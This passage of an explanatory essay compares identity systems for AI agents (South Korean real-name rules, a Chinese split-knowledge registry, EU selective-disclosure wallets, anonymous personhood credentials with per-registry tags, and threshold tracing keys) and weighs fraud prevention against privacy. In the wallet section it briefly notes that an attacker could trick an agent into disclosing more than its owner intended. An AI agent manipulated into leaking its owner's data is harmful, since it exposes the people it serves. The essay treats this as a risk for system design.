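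Checking each person only once lets a fraudster spread the price of a straw registrant over many agents. If the registrant charges $200 (an invented figure), a single agent costs the fraudster $200, while 1,000 agents cost 20 cents each. A new face check for every agent would raise the fraudster's cost, but it would also burden honest companies that register thousands of agents.

A limit on the number of agents per person would be less intrusive. SIC can already see how many agents share a reference number, so it could notice an individual with 1,000 agents and ask for another face check without learning their name. The paper doesn't describe such a limit.

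The face check also excludes some honest people, because anyone it fails to recognise can't register an agent. Facial recognition works less well for some groups than others. The builders leave it to the police ministry to provide a remedy.

### Linking a person's activities across agents

Someone who uses one agent to manage an illness and another to look for a job may not want anyone to know that both belong to the same person. In the Chinese system, businesses can't tell this from the credentials, but SIC can. SIC has one reference number for all of a person's agents, so it can group them under one pseudonym, and the police ministry could supply the name. A separate reference number for each agent would prevent this grouping, but it would make it harder to block all of a banned person's agents.

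Businesses can still track each agent separately. An agent's address is the same everywhere, so a pharmacy, a hotel and an airline could combine their records of what it did. They may also be able to guess whose agent it is without a credential, for example if it keeps booking appointments for one household. They can also link a helper agent to its parent if it shares the parent's keys.

Such records can reveal more than a browsing history. Flanagan points out that an agent's requests may show what someone wanted to achieve, what limits they set and which decisions they were willing to delegate. Searches for flats might suggest that someone is moving, but their instructions to an AI agent might include the most they can pay and the date they have to leave.

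An agent could prevent much of this tracking by using a different address and key for each business. But businesses couldn't then build a record of its behaviour, which is one of the main reasons to give agents identities. Research such as *Unlinkable and Decentralized Credential Management for Agentic AI* tries to stop outsiders from linking an agent's sessions while still letting the agent prove that it is legitimate.

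### Wallets that disclose selected facts

The European Union's digital identity wallet instead lets people hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal. In a common design, the issuer hashes each fact, such as a name or date of birth, together with a random number, then signs the list of hashes. To prove one fact, the holder reveals it and its random number. The other party recomputes the hash and finds it in the signed list, but learns nothing about the other facts.

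This could help with the false invoice. If the payer required the supplier's agent to prove its company's legal name and registration number, the look-alike would have to disclose the wrong company or refuse. Unlike the Chinese credential, such proof would give the payer a reliable name to compare with its accounts.

Selective disclosure is less useful for limiting or banning people. Proof that someone is over 18 doesn't distinguish them from any other adult, so a registry can't tell whether the same person has come back. It could ask for a fact that never changes, such as an identity number, but then it would hold much the same data as the Korean websites did. A registry also couldn't trace a fraudster who had revealed only their age, unless the issuer could work out whose credential it was.

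In current European designs, issuers may be able to track the people who hold their credentials. A credential carries the same signature every time its holder uses it, so an issuer that obtains a business's records can recognise its own signature. Businesses can also compare signatures with each other. EU law forbids issuers to track people this way without permission, but the credential format doesn't prevent it. Giving each person many single-use copies would stop businesses from matching signatures, though the issuer could still recognise every copy.

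Wallets also don't stop a business from asking for too much information. Google Wallet requires services to register before they can request real IDs. Google's *在线接受数字凭据* lists a privacy policy and a video of the whole process among the requirements. Registration protects users from some bad requests, but it also lets Google decide who may ask for identification.

Nobody can approve thousands of an agent's disclosures by hand, so the owner would have to set rules in advance. An attacker might still trick the agent into revealing more than the owner intended.

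### Credentials that prove a person is unique

Anonymous credentials also hide the signature. The holder gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that they have a valid credential without revealing it. Two proofs share nothing that would let the issuer or a business link them.

A registry can also use this kind of credential to limit each person's registrations. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, propose that an issuer give each person one credential, which they can use under a different pseudonym at each service. To allow each person *k* agents, the registry could require a tag with every registration:

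tag = F(*s*, registry name, *i*)

Here *s* is a secret tied to the credential, *i* is a number from 1 to *k*, and F is a function whose results look random to anyone who doesn't know *s*. The registrant proves that the tag follows this formula without revealing *s* or *i*. If *k* is 5, a sixth registration must repeat one of the five earlier tags, and the registry can reject it. The formula gives different tags for another registry's name, so the two registries can't compare their customers.

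How well a ban works depends on *k*, the number of tags each person has. With one tag per person, the registry can ban someone permanently without knowing who they are, but it can also see which agents belong to the same person. With five, it can't see which agents share an owner, and an owner who has one agent banned still has four registrations left. More complex schemes solve this by letting registrants prove that none of the banned tags is theirs, but they take more computing.

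This scheme works only if the issuer gives each person one secret. If the issuer replaces the secrets of people who lose their phones, a banned fraudster can get a new one by claiming to have lost theirs. People with two nationalities might get credentials from two countries. A straw registrant's credential is also genuine, though with *k* at 5 it would support only five agents instead of 1,000. AIRS applies a similar limit to each chip, but a fraudster can buy more chips.

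Companies don't fit this model well. A person has only one body for an issuer to check but can form dozens of companies, so a limit per company would do little unless the issuer also found out who owned each one.

A basic anonymous credential doesn't allow tracing. After the false invoice, the registry could ban the tag, but the police would have no name. Some designs include an encrypted name that only a group of institutions acting together can decrypt.

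| Approach | Limit per person | Exclusion | Tracing after harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean websites, 2007–2012 | Possible with the resident registration number | By each website | From the website's records |
| Chinese split-knowledge system | SIC could impose one | All of a person's agents, through SIC, if a government agency asks | A legal authority that compels both bodies |
| Wallet with selective disclosure | Only if people disclose a stable identifier | Only if people disclose a stable identifier | Only if someone kept identifying data |
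| Anonymous credential with tags | Yes, at each registry | Yes, with one tag per person or a more complex scheme | No |
| Anonymous credential with a shared key for tracing | Yes, at each registry | Yes, with one tag per person or a more complex scheme | Enough of the institutions that hold the key |

### Who should hold the key

Suppose five institutions each hold part of a key, and any three of them can reveal a name. If each independently approved 10% of improper requests (an invented figure), at least three would approve about 0.9% of them. If two bodies must both approve, as in China, the figure is 1%, so having more institutions hardly helps in this example. If one government controls all five, they aren't independent, and when one approves an improper request, the others may too.

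With a shared key, a thief who copied the registry's records would still need parts of the key from three institutions, and tracing could continue if one or two institutions were unavailable. The builders concede that this design resists abuse better than theirs. They chose the two-body split because the police ministry's service already works that way, and a shared key would have required rebuilding it.

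They suggest choosing between these systems by asking whether people have more to fear from companies or from the state. If companies are the greater threat, it makes sense for the state to hold the records and hide names from companies, but if the state is, people should hold their own credentials. The answer may differ between users of the same registry, since a shopper may worry mostly about advertisers and a dissident mostly about the police.

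It will also differ between countries. The builders predict that a country whose courts constrain tracing will refuse tracing requests from a country whose courts don't, unless the requests meet its own legal standards, and that agent commerce will split between these two groups of countries. A European payer might then be able to verify that a Chinese agent has a real owner but have no practical way to identify that owner after a fraud.
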